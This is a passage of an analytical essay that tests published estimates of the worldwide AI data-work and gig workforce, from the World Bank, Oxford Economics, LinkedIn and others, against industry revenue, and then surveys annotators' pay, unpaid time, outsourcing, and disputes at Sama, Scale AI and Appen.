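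The main question described people who find "short, ONLINE tasks or jobs through a website or an app" and continued, "Does this describe ANY work you did in the last 12 Months?" It didn't mention AI, and a web designer with one client or a student who once filled in a paid survey could answer yes, as could an annotator who labelled images all year.

The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and education, and multiplied each country's share of gig workers by its number of internet users. To cover countries they hadn't surveyed, they used web traffic again. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, for example, had 17.5 million gig workers by this method and produced 80.6 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's visits to gig platforms, so the estimate for the whole region was:

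17.5 million ÷ 0.806 = 21.7 million

This assumes that a gig worker in Ghana generates as much traffic as one in Kenya. The regional estimates add up to 412.5 million people, so each of the 956 gig workers surveyed represents about 430,000 others.

The survey didn't cover North America, so the researchers added 22 million people based on a 2016 estimate of 44 million registered users of online platforms, half of whom they assumed were in the United States. The total of 435 million therefore includes both people who said they had worked and people who had only registered, though the second group makes up just 5 per cent of it.

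Many of the people in the survey's total did little gig work. The researchers classed 132.5 million as main gig workers, who worked longer hours and earned a larger share of their income from gigs. Someone working more than 20 hours a week, for example, had to earn at least a quarter of their income from gigs to qualify. Another 173.7 million were secondary workers. The remaining 106.2 million were marginal workers, working less than ten hours a week and earning less than a quarter of their income from gigs.

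The report describes several possible sources of error in its estimate. The surveyed countries had more gig workers than their neighbours, which could push the estimate up. Other research found that this kind of survey reaches too many young, male and educated people, and weighting may not fully correct for that. But gig workers were among those most likely to abandon the questionnaire, which could push the estimate down.

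The researchers also checked their results against official data. Vietnam's 2021 labour force survey asked people whether they regularly used the internet for work. The researchers counted self-employed people who did so in occupations similar to online gig work, and applied the same proportions to the Philippines. The Bank's figure for main gig workers was 6 per cent lower than this count in the Philippines and almost 20 per cent higher in Vietnam. Its figure including secondary and marginal workers was more than four times the count.

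If the survey overcounted by a factor of four everywhere, the 412.5 million would fall to about 100 million. That is probably too large a correction, because official labour surveys often miss small side jobs, and two countries (one of them using the other's proportions) are a weak test of a worldwide figure. Still, the check gives some support to the estimate of main gig workers, but none to the 435 million that people quote.

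Another problem with quoting the two figures as a range is that they count different things. The 154 million are people who registered, whether or not they worked, while the 435 million are mostly people who said they had worked in the past year. A range for people doing gig work would have to start at the Bank's 52 million active workers, or lower.

### Most registered workers have never been paid

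How much lower depends on how many account holders ever get a job. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How many online workers are there in the world?*, tried to find out. They listed 351 online freelancing platforms, including microwork sites such as Mechanical Turk, and found 140 million registered accounts on 162 of them. They used a model to estimate another 23 million on the rest, for a total of 163 million. The model was not very accurate, but its errors matter less here because the researchers had observed most of the accounts directly.

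Dividing the 163 million accounts by 1.83 accounts per person gives 89 million people. The Bank's estimate of 154 million people is 73 per cent higher, perhaps partly because its team looked harder for local platforms and those in languages other than English.

Few of the accounts had ever been used for work. Kässi and colleagues estimated that 14 million had completed at least one job and 3.3 million had completed ten jobs or earned $1,000. After adjusting for people with several accounts and accounts shared by several people, they estimated 9.3 million and 2.2 million workers. An earlier version of their paper gave unadjusted figures of 19 million and 5 million, so both sets of numbers appear in other people's work.

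These figures are shaky too. Only seven platforms revealed how many of their registered workers had ever worked, and the shares ran from 0.2 to 36.8 per cent. The estimate of 14 million uses the average share, 8.6 per cent. Using the median, 1.3 per cent, would reduce it to about 2 million, while using the highest share and the highest plausible number of accounts would raise it to 75 million. The true number could be anywhere in between, but even 75 million is less than half the registered accounts.

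| Estimate | What it counts | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| Kässi and colleagues | Accounts | 163 |
| | People with accounts | 89 |
| | People who ever completed a job | 9.3 |
| | People with ten jobs or $1,000 in earnings | 2.2 |
| World Bank, from platforms | People with accounts | 154 |
| | People active, judged by web traffic | 52 |
| World Bank, from its survey | Main gig workers, without North America | 132.5 |
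| | Everyone who did any gig work in a year, with an older figure for North America | 435 |

Growth between 2021 and 2022 can't explain the gap between 9.3 million and 435 million. The survey could find people on Chinese and local platforms that the other methods missed, and it relied on respondents' own descriptions of their work. Someone who sold handmade jewellery through an app could have said yes if she thought that counted as an online job, and nobody has checked how often this happened.

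Mechanical Turk's half a million registrations also overstate its workforce. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a paper about using the site for research, cites an estimate of around 100,000 workers in total. Other researchers used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count fish. They recruit one group of workers, then another, and see how many people are in both:

pool = (first group × second group) ÷ people in both

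If two groups of 1,000 workers have 200 people in common, the pool is about 5,000. At the low end, studies using this method found that the average laboratory could reach fewer than 10,000 workers in any three months. That figure covers only the workers available to one laboratory, not everyone on the site, but it is far below half a million.

Claartje ter Hoeven's team at Utrecht University interviewed more than 5,000 data workers in 27 EU countries. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, she says that most try the work for a while and then stop, and that very few try to make a living from it. A survey that asks about data work in the past 12 months therefore includes people who tried it briefly and have already quit.

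Older estimates also distinguished registered workers from active ones. In a 2015 World Bank report, Kuek and colleagues estimated that 48 million online workers were registered in 2013 and assumed that about 10 per cent of them were active. A 2016 study by Codagnone and colleagues, the source of the Bank's later figure for North America, found 52.6 million registrations on 39 platforms, some of them for local work. Kässi and colleagues applied the 2015 report's assumptions to their own data and got 130 million accounts, so most of the rise since 2013 was real growth in accounts. They found much less growth in the work people completed.

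### How much microwork is data work?

The World Bank's follow-up note, *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, estimates that 156.4 million people do microwork, which it defines as small digital tasks that take seconds or minutes. This second World Bank figure seems closer to what the critics need, because a lot of image labelling fits that definition.

The 156.4 million was calculated as 35.9 per cent of the 435 million, so it has all the problems of the larger figure. The percentage comes from the 2022 survey, in which 16.5 per cent of gig workers did only microwork and 19.4 per cent did both microwork and freelancing. The same percentage of the Bank's 52 million active workers would be about 19 million people.

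Not all microwork is data work, either. The note lists 33 kinds of microtask. Data annotation, image annotation and several others could produce training data, but the list also includes liking social media posts, commenting on blogs, taking part in market research and testing websites. Some workers write fake reviews or click on search results to push a site up the rankings. These people do hidden work for technology companies' customers, but they aren't training AI.

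On one large microwork platform, 45 per cent of tasks involved collecting data. The note's example is going to a business to check its details, though the category could also include recording voices for a speech model. The next most common tasks were search engine optimisation and driving traffic to websites. The authors warn that the mix of tasks differs on other platforms, so even a precise share of data work on this one wouldn't give a worldwide total.

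Earlier research by the International Labour Organization has the same difficulty. *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports the organisation's survey of 3,500 workers on five microtask platforms. In a presentation of this research, Grimshaw (2018) lists ten kinds of microtask, one of which is data annotation and AI. Transcription, categorisation and content moderation are listed separately, although each can also be data work. For example, a worker paid to transcribe an interview may not know whether the company will archive the transcript, which would make the job ordinary clerical work, or use it to train speech recognition, which would make it data work.

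Nobody knows what share of microwork is data work. The Bank's note says that the need for AI training data largely drives the growth of microwork, but for this it cites only a study of French workers by Tubaro and colleagues, which doesn't measure what share of the world's microtasks is done for AI.

The count also depends on whether "data worker" means someone who does mostly data work or someone who has done any. The average microworker on the platform in the Bank's note did 11 different kinds of task. Most microworkers may well have tagged an image, so the number of people who have ever done data work could be very large even if the amount of data work was fairly small. Only about 10 per cent of the microworkers in the platform survey were main workers, and 56 per cent were marginal.

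Here is what that could mean for the total. Suppose the 156 million is right, that the average person does five hours of microwork a week, and that a fifth of this is data work:

156 million × (5 ÷ 40) × 0.2 = 3.9 million full-time equivalents

The five hours and the fifth are invented, and halving or doubling either would change the result by as much.

The size of the annotation market is a reason to doubt that anything like 156 million people regularly do paid data work. Oxford Economics' *Impact of Data Annotation* (2025), which Scale AI commissioned, puts the US market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024. Divided among 156 million people, that is at most about $32 each for the year, though the figure excludes spending by buyers in other countries.

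### Casilli's 160 million

Casilli has been more careful with the Bank's numbers than many of the people who repeat them. *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023), written soon after the report came out, correctly described the range as covering freelancing and microtasks, and called it "staggering". Three years later, on Democracy Now!, he complained that the Bank was vague about the number. He thought there were probably 160 million people in 2021 and more now.

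Casilli doesn't say in the interview where the 160 million comes from, but the likely source is the 163 million that Kässi and colleagues published in 2021. They were at Oxford or had links to it, and in a 2025 interview, *The myth of automation* (Arets), Casilli said that "World Bank or Oxford estimates" suggest a ballpark of 150 million data workers. If this is his source, his figure counts accounts for every kind of online freelancing. The same researchers estimated that more than nine in ten of those accounts had never been used for a paid job.

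The estimates of 154 million people registered for gig work, 156 million who do microwork and 163 million accounts measure different things, and none is a count of data workers. The confusion is understandable, because the three figures happen to be almost the same size and a reader could reasonably think that they confirmed each other.

On Democracy Now!, Casilli specifically excluded drivers and delivery workers, and talked about poorly paid people who describe images or transcribe sentences. His broader definition, which includes delivery apps and unpaid captchas, could support a high number, since hundreds of millions of people certainly solve captchas. But that number would include people very different from the ones he was describing.

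His claim that the number is rising is better supported. He says his team's own estimates for several countries have gone up over the years. He also finds more workers willing to talk, although this could be because they are better organised. Developers have spent far more on human data since 2021, so a rise in the number of data workers is plausible, though some of that money went to expensive specialists. But a rise isn't evidence that the number started at 160 million rather than 5 million.

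Some organisations avoid the problem by making a smaller claim. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German government's development agency, GIZ, says only that AI systems rely on "millions of human workers". That is probably true, and the worldwide estimates don't support much more. Hundreds of millions of people might have done some data work at some point, but no survey has measured this.

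## What do counts of the annotation industry show?

Another way to estimate the workforce is to look at the companies that sell data work. Some of them know how many people they pay. Their revenue also limits their workers' total earnings, so anyone can check a headcount against it.

### Scaling up from one company

The most detailed study of the industry is *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI paid the consultancy Oxford Economics to produce. It puts worldwide revenue in 2024 at between $8.2 billion and $15.1 billion. The lower figure is the sum of the annotation revenue that companies had made public. Oxford Economics calls it conservative because some big companies don't report this revenue separately. But it could also count some money twice, since a vendor's revenue includes the fees it passes on to subcontractors. The higher figure is the average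 of six market-research reports.

The same reports attribute about a third of the market to the United States, which gives a range of $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion. The economists used $3.8 billion, roughly the middle of that range, and concluded that the industry provided "earning opportunities" for about 200,000 Americans, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. (They write "nearly 200,000" in their summary and "more than 200,000" in their conclusion.) An earning opportunity means a person who got some paid work. The economists adjusted for people who work on several platforms but give no minimum number of hours.

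Nobody counted these 200,000 people. Scale knows how many Americans work for it, and the economists combined Scale's data with their estimate of the whole US market. They don't publish the formula, but the simplest one would be:

US workers = Scale's US workers × (US market ÷ Scale's US revenue)

If Scale had 40,000 American workers and a fifth of the market, for example, the total would be 200,000. The headcount estimate is therefore as uncertain as the revenue estimate. A market of $2.7 billion would give about 142,000 workers, and one of $5.0 billion about 263,000.

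The formula also assumes that other vendors need as many workers per dollar of revenue as Scale does. The Oxford Economics figures give 53 workers per million dollars for Scale. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* estimates that Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and used about 50,000 contractors, or 42 per million. Mercor has about 30,000 contractors and a rumoured revenue of $2 billion, or 15 per million. If much of the market resembles Mercor, extrapolating from Scale greatly overestimates the number of workers.

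The study's figures also imply an upper limit on average pay. Oxford Economics estimates that the industry directly added $2.1 billion to US GDP, counting annotators' and employees' earnings, company profits and some taxes. Even if all of it had gone to the 209,000 people, they would have averaged about $10,000 each. If the 9,000 full-time employees cost $100,000 each, at most $6,000 was left for each of the others, equal to about eight hours of work a week at $15 an hour.

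Both critics and supporters of Scale could cite these numbers. The industry gave work to many Americans, but most of them can't have made a living from it.

The study's headline figure for the contribution to GDP is larger, at $5.7 billion, because it adds $1.6 billion for suppliers and $2.0 billion for spending by workers and employees. Oxford Economics notes that this total does not account for what the same people and resources would have produced otherwise. This matters because 93 per cent of the annotators it surveyed said they would look for other ways to earn if the work were no longer available.

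### What 914 Outlier workers can tell us

For that survey, Oxford Economics sent emails in October 2025 to a random selection of Americans who work on Outlier, a platform that Scale owns. It kept 914 replies after removing contradictory and incomplete ones. It doesn't say how many people it emailed, so we can't tell how many didn't reply.

Some 84 per cent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. But most were not doing scientific or technical work. 52 per cent said they had contributed most to language, creative writing or general projects, and only 15 per cent said biology, mathematics or coding.

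Oxford Economics reports that 94 per cent of the sample had other "professional or educational activities". This description is generous, because it covers stay-at-home parents, retired people and a quarter of the sample whose only other activity was more freelance work. Half had a job or business outside the gig economy, and 23 per cent had a full-time job. So professionals who train models in the evening after a full day's work are a minority, even on a platform that recruits them.

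| Usual hours per week on Outlier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | 14% |
| 5–9 | 16% |
| 10–19 | 24% |
| 20–29 | 24% |
| 30–39 | 14% |
| 40 or more | 9% |

Taking the middle of each band gives an average of 19 to 20 hours, which is hard to reconcile with the study's other numbers. If 200,000 people worked those hours every week, they would work about 200 million hours a year. Even if the entire $2.1 billion went to their pay, leaving nothing for profit or for the 9,000 employees, they would earn at most $10.50 an hour, compared with a median of $15 in the CWA survey.

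The most likely explanation is that many of the 200,000 worked for only part of the year. The headcount includes people who quit after two weeks, but they are less likely to answer a survey than people still working. Respondents were also told to include onboarding and research, which may have been unpaid.

The survey is therefore decent evidence about active American workers on one platform, but it doesn't cover annotators in Nairobi or people who quit. Scale also helped prepare the questions, several of which asked workers to agree that flexibility or extra income had drawn them to the role. The published results cover what people spent their earnings on, from car repairs to student loans, but not how much they earned.

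### Market reports that differ fifteenfold

The $15.1 billion average draws on market research reports, whose estimates vary widely. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a Grand View Research figure of $3.77 billion for 2024. Grand View Research is also one of the six publishers that Oxford Economics used, though Oxford Economics may have used a different report. MarketPublishers' *Global AI Data Annotation Market Growth* (2026) gives an even lower estimate.

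| Estimate of the world market | Year | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| MarketPublishers | 2025 | $1.0bn |
| Grand View Research | 2024 | $3.8bn |
| Oxford Economics, adding up companies | 2024 | $8.2bn |
| Oxford Economics, average of market reports | 2024 | $15.1bn |

The lowest estimate, MarketPublishers' $974 million for 2025, is almost certainly too low as a measure of all data work, because Scale AI alone took in about $870 million the year before. MarketPublishers lists Scale among the leading companies, but not Surge or Mercor. It may be using a narrow definition of the market, but the free summary of its $3,660 report doesn't give one that would exclude those two, and describes the method only as "hundreds of bottom-up qualitative and quantitative market inputs".

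Differing definitions probably explain much of the spread. Some reports cover both annotation software and the annotators' work, and others may cover only one. Most seem to include labelling for driverless cars and medical scans, which is data work but unrelated to chatbots, so none of these totals measures the labour behind frontier models.

Forecasts differ just as much. MarketPublishers expects growth of 6.4 per cent a year, while the Grand View figures imply about 29 per cent up to 2030. Oxford Economics assumes 25 per cent, based on a 2022 forecast for annotation tools. I would put more weight on adding up company revenues than on any of these reports, because at least we know what went into the sum.

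### Payrolls and national totals

A company's payroll is better evidence than a market estimate because it records actual payments. Mercor reportedly pays its roughly 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

The $133 average includes contractors who did nothing that day, so it understates what a day's work pays. If only a third were working, they would have earned an average of $400. Over a week, the average across all contractors is $933, or just under 19 hours' work at an assumed $50 an hour, so the 30,000 contractors would amount to fewer than 15,000 full-time workers.

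$4 million a day is about $1.5 billion a year, the size MarketPublishers expects the global annotation market to reach in 2032.

Companies often quote the size of their network instead of the number of people they pay. Sacra puts Mercor's network at about 300,000 vetted experts, ten times the number Mercor pays.

Lists of companies can also overstate the workforce by counting people who don't work with data. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 firms that provide content moderation or annotation on the continent and gives workforce sizes for ten. The largest, Africashore, is listed with 3,047,956 employees, more than Walmart has. Teleperformance Nigeria is listed with 410,000 and Majorel Kenya with 82,000, but these look like worldwide totals for their parent groups, where most staff answer phones. Adding up the column would overstate the number of African data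 workers by more than three and a half million. The map is useful for showing which companies operate where, and the paper warns that workforce numbers are unclear for firms that rely on remote workers.

Ephantus Kanyugi, vice president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator that about 400 people joined the association in its first week and that it now has about 700 members. The membership figure must understate the number of data workers in Kenya, but it at least counts people who identified themselves.

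The news site BehanBox reports that roughly a million data annotators in India "may be active by 2028". This is a forecast, so it shouldn't be listed among counts of current workers. It also looks high next to the worldwide market of more than $8 billion cited in the same sentence. If half of that money went to annotators, a million Indians would get $4,000 each, with nothing left for annotators in Kenya, the Philippines or the United States. A million active annotators is believable only if many of them work a few hours a week or the market grows much larger.

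### LinkedIn's annotators and CSET's engineers

LinkedIn estimates that employers created 1.3 million AI jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025. This is the largest recent estimate that names annotators specifically, and Shapero cites it as evidence that AI is adding jobs. The report says data annotators account for most of the growth, so the largest of the five totals in its chart, 774,000 (59 per cent), must be theirs. The other jobs are for AI engineers, heads of AI, forensic analysts and "forward-deployed" engineers, who help customers fit AI into their work.

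Most of the jobs that LinkedIn cites as evidence that AI creates employment therefore involve the work that critics accuse AI companies of hiding.

How LinkedIn counted them is less clear. *Struggling to remain relevant during the AI watercooler chat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Sue Duke, LinkedIn's head of public policy, as saying there had been "an explosion of them on the platform". According to Social Media Today, a related LinkedIn list of growing occupations uses the job changes people enter in their own profiles. If the 774,000 also comes from profiles, someone who spent a weekend on Outlier and added "data annotator" to her page may count as a new job.

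LinkedIn also says that these roles "didn't exist five years ago". But Tubaro and colleagues had described annotators in France by 2020, so some of the growth could be existing work under a new job title. On the other hand, LinkedIn's data leave out annotators who have no profile, and there may be many of them in countries where few people use the site.

The industry's revenue gives some idea of how many of these can be full-time jobs. If all 774,000 paid $20,000 a year, wages would total $15.5 billion, more than even Oxford Economics' higher estimate of that revenue.

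It is natural to compare annotators with the engineers who get the credit for AI. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, estimated that about 519,000 people in the US were developing AI systems in March 2026. They work at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They trained a program to recognise job advertisements for people who design, train or deploy AI, ran it on every US advertisement in their database, and then used this formula for each occupation:

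AI developers = people employed × share of advertisements that are for AI development

About 52 per cent of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so 100,000 data scientists would count as 52,000 AI developers. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether, for AI roles, the share of advertisements matches the share of workers. The choice of definition affects the count even more, since CSET's previous method, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million people, or 54 times as many.

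The new definition probably excludes annotators because it refers to engineering work, though Rathinam and Kinoshita never mention annotators. It does include project managers and other non-technical staff who contribute directly to building a system. A person who ranks answers for a reward model arguably contributes as directly as a project manager does.

The US has about two and a half AI developers for every annotator in the Oxford Economics study. The gap is wider when measured in hours worked. At $15 an hour, $2.1 billion buys at most 140 million hours, the equivalent of 70,000 full-time workers, so developers would outnumber full-time-equivalent annotators by more than seven to one if most developers work full time.

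But the 519,000 include people who build fraud detectors for banks, and annotators outside the US are not counted. The comparison changes for the companies that build frontier models. LinkedIn puts the average foundation-model company at 2,400 employees, so a dozen would have about 29,000. Sacra estimates that Surge alone uses 50,000 contractors to serve about 12 frontier labs. Contractors work fewer hours, and some of those labs are part of much larger companies such as Google, but it is quite possible that more people have worked on frontier models as contractors than as employees.

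### Checking the size claim against the money

All these counts have gaps, but revenue gives a way to test the claim that hundreds of millions of people do this work:

full-time equivalents = revenue × share paid to workers ÷ annual full-time pay

A revenue of $10 billion falls within Oxford Economics' range. Half of that, or $5 billion, is a reasonable guess for the amount that reaches workers. A half share is lower than Mercor's, which would be about 73 per cent if its rumoured revenue is right, and close to the 55 per cent of US revenue that Oxford Economics counts as direct value added. The table also gives results for much higher and lower assumptions.

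| Revenue | Share paid to workers | Full-time pay per year | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 50% | $5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $10bn | 50% | $50,000 | 100,000 |
| $15.1bn | 75% | $5,000 | 2,265,000 |
| $1bn | 50% | $50,000 | 10,000 |

The answer depends mostly on pay, and nobody knows the worldwide average. A mixture of pay levels is more realistic than any single row. If half of the $5 billion goes to specialists on $50,000 a year and half to annotators on $5,000, it pays for 50,000 specialists and 500,000 annotators. Specialists would then get half the money for about a tenth of the hours. Articles about well-paid experts and articles about workers on $2.50 an hour can therefore both be accurate.

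No reasonable assumptions produce numbers close to those that critics repeat. Divided among the 154 million people in the World Bank's lower estimate of online gig workers, the $5 billion is only about $32 each per year, enough to pay for about 13 hours of work at $2.50 an hour.

Employing 154 million people full time at $5,000 a year would cost $770 billion. If wages were half of revenue, the industry would need $1.5 trillion in revenue, about a hundred times Oxford Economics' higher estimate and more than the world's capital spending on AI in 2026.

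A large headcount is possible if most people do very little. A million full-time equivalents could be 8 million people working five hours a week, or 40 million working one hour. The German development agency's "millions of human workers" is therefore easily consistent with the amount of money in the industry. Tens of millions would be consistent only if most of them did annotation as an occasional odd job, and anyone who cites such a number should state that assumption.

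The calculation misses people whom developers employ or hire directly, including engineers at a car company who label its road footage, because their work isn't part of vendors' revenue. It also misses time that workers spend without pay. In the CWA survey, 66 per cent of respondents waited at their computers for tasks for at least three hours a week and 26 per cent for more than eight, but only 30 per cent said they were paid for waiting. Three hours of waiting would add about 10 per cent to the median of 29 paid hours, and eight hours would add about 28 per cent. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many workers also go unpaid for training and meetings.

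These omissions could matter a lot to the workers, but including them would not make the size claim true. In-house work would have to be more than 150 times as large as everything vendors sell to raise the total from one million full-time equivalents to 154 million. Captchas and other unpaid contributions don't count, because the claim is about paid work.

On the other hand, the number of full-time equivalents behind frontier models is probably smaller than the figure in the table, because part of the $10 billion pays for software and part pays for labelling that isn't used for language models.

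### The untraceable 450,000

One published figure does fall within the range that revenue allows. "Ghost Work 2.0" estimates that more than 450,000 annotators and prompt-raters worldwide earn a median of $2.10 an hour, according to *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the dangers of language models.

The reference is to a paper with a different title, *Ghost Work in Modern Business: Opportunities and Challenges*, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how anyone arrived at the number. Their other references don't inspire confidence. They cite a paper on toxicity in vision-language models for a claim that clinical psychologists found trauma symptoms in content moderators, and another reference is a link to a Google search.

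The figure of 450,000 workers is plausible. If they all worked full time at $2.10 an hour, together they would earn $1.9 billion a year, which the industry could easily afford. But without a source that shows who counted these workers and how, the figure is no better supported than the hundreds of millions, even though it is probably much closer to the truth.

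## What are data workers paid, and what keeps them out of sight?

Nobody has a list of the world's data workers to sample from, so researchers can't measure a worldwide median wage. They have surveyed the workers they could reach, so each published wage describes one group.

Four recent projects studied different groups of data workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed Americans, many of whom rate Google's products through outside vendors. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people on two microtask websites, carried out for DiPLab, the research group that Casilli and Tubaro founded. *An AI job boom?* (2026), by Fan Yang, a researcher at Melbourne Law School, describes the ten interviews completed so far. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers investigated their own workplaces.

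| Where | People | How they came to take part | Pay | Who is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 160 | Social media and worker networks | Median $15 an hour | People outside those networks, and anyone who had left the work more than six months earlier |
| Egypt | 639 | A task posted on Microworkers and Clickworker | Average $1.22 an hour | Annotators in offices, and people who use only other platforms |
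| China and Australia | 10 | Interviews | From A$6 a day or less to A$400–800 an hour | Nearly everyone, with a sample this small |
| Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany | 19 | They joined the project as researchers | No common figure | People with no wish, or no freedom, to report on their job |

The American survey probably attracted people with complaints, because its questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, told respondents that one aim was to help organisations "working to build worker power". The survey's median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week comes to $22,620 a year if the work continues all year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

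Unpaid time spent waiting for tasks lowers that hourly rate. Someone on the median pay and hours effectively earns $13.59 an hour if they wait three hours a week, and $11.76 if they wait eight.

The Egyptian respondents' low monthly income has more to do with short hours than with an hourly rate below what other Egyptian jobs pay. They averaged $58.76 a month from platforms, against a minimum wage of about $147, but the minimum wage is for a full-time job and they worked only 12.3 hours a week on average. A full-time month of 173 hours at $1.22 an hour would bring in $211. The low income is still a problem for workers who can't get more tasks, and three in four respondents said they depended on the platforms to pay their bills.

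Raymond and colleagues also say that hourly rates "remain frozen", comparing $1.22 with $4.43 in the International Labour Organization's 2018 survey, but those figures would mean a fall of more than 70 per cent. The older figure covers 75 countries, so the comparison can't show whether pay in Egypt froze or fell. The researchers' definition of data work is also broad and includes watching videos and liking posts.

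The 19 accounts in the Data Workers' Inquiry can't be used to calculate average pay, but they include details a questionnaire might miss. Alexis Chávez reports that Amazon paid some Mechanical Turk workers in gift cards, which are hard to live on in a country with an unstable currency. In its summary of the accounts, the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung says that firms in Kenya targeted people living in slums, and that some migrants in Germany had residence permits tied to their contracts. Workers who would lose their right to stay in the country if they lost their job are in a poor position to complain about pay.

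### From a cent a picture to $300 an hour

Piece rates of a cent or two are easier to judge as hourly pay:

hourly pay = price per task × 3,600 ÷ seconds per task

A worker paid one cent a picture earns $3.60 an hour if each picture takes ten seconds, and $1.20, about the Egyptian average, if each takes thirty. A badly written instruction that slows everyone down therefore lowers their hourly earnings.

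AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised pay for jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of that gap may reflect different jobs, since the category could include both surgeons and bookkeepers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

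The high rates are real offers, but "up to $400 an hour" is a bad guide to what a typical lawyer on these platforms earns in a month, because advertisements don't show how many people got the work or for how many hours. Yang's interviewees say the specialised tasks are rare and hard to get. An American with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, apart from one task, she and her colleagues did the same work as people without higher degrees.

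### The third of the time that nobody pays for

Platform workers also spend time finding tasks, taking qualification tests and reading instructions. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study, which it doesn't name, in which workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week on a platform. Of those hours, 7.8, or about 34 per cent, were unpaid.

That figure would be weak evidence alone, because people are bad at remembering how they spent their time. But *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) measured unpaid time directly. A hundred Mechanical Turk workers installed a browser plugin that tracked them for a week while they completed 40,903 tasks, and 33 per cent of their time was unpaid. For online freelancers of all kinds, Rani of the International Labour Organization gives about 28 per cent. So a quarter to a third seems a fair estimate for people who find their own tasks on a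 platform. This estimate doesn't cover annotators who work a shift in an office in Nairobi.

If a third of a worker's hours are unpaid, a rate of $15 an hour falls to $10 for each hour worked. John, a British doctoral student who worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier, told AlgorithmWatch that he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months. The unpaid training reduced his average pay from $15 an hour to $11.25, below the UK minimum wage.

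Fairwork (2022), a project that scores online work platforms, found that 186 of the 613 workers it surveyed had not been paid for a task they finished. In its 2025 survey of more than 750 workers, 31 per cent reported non-payment, according to HRreview. These surveys cover many kinds of online work, and Fairwork doesn't claim that its 2022 sample is representative.

### OpenAI, Sama and what followed in Kenya

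The best-known example of low pay in the industry is work done for OpenAI. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and other harm, to train software to detect them. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that the Kenyan workers had taken home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts priced their work at $12.50 an hour. Sama had to cover its offices, managers and other costs from the difference, so it wasn't all profit. But the case shows that the price a developer pays for data can be a poor guide to what the workers earn.

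Sama ended that work in 2022. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data workers have since sued the company repeatedly over low pay and post-traumatic stress. Moderators there who reviewed posts for Meta organised a union, and Meta has argued that it isn't responsible for the conditions of people hired by an intermediary. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which has about 700 members, now campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to confidentiality agreements it considers draconian.

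The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, frame by frame, for an AI company. Then he started a second job as the person behind AI "sex bots", exchanging messages with people he believed were in the United States. If they thought they were talking to software, this is a clear case of a person standing in for a machine. He told Koebler that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

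Organising has had mixed results. In 2023, people in the US who rated Google's products through the vendor Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The following year, Google ended its contract with Appen, which relied on Google for about 30 per cent of its revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that the pay rise caused the decision, but workers at other vendors could easily conclude that it did. In Kenya, the scale of the risk of losing work became clear in March 2024, when Scale AI's platform Remotasks closed thousands of African workers' accounts, as one of the Inquiry's reports describes.

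In California, former workers have filed at least three suits against Scale AI since October 2024. One alleges that Scale promised Steve McKinney $25 an hour, paid him only part of it, and wrongly treated him as an independent contractor. Another alleges that Scale and two other defendants dismissed more than 500 people without the 60 days' notice the law requires.

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about identity checks and screen monitoring on Outlier. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses these practices and that workers agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November. Workers say the company monitors them too closely, which is a separate concern from the claim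 that they are hidden from the public.

### Does outsourcing hide the workers?

Most data workers are several contracts away from the company whose model they improve. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva, of the Dutch research group SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers of data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

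More than one contractor can separate a data worker from the AI company. Some of the Americans who rate Google's AI work for a staffing firm called Digitive, which supplies them to GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. AWU-CWA and TechEquity count at least seven such staffing firms under GlobalLogic alone. Two people doing the same task can have different holidays and sick pay, and they may not know which company set the deadline.

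All of this could happen without anyone intending to hide the workers. A developer that wants 5,000 raters in March and 500 in June would rather not hire them itself, and having several suppliers lets it bargain over price. Many companies also hire their cleaners through a contractor without meaning to conceal that people do the work.

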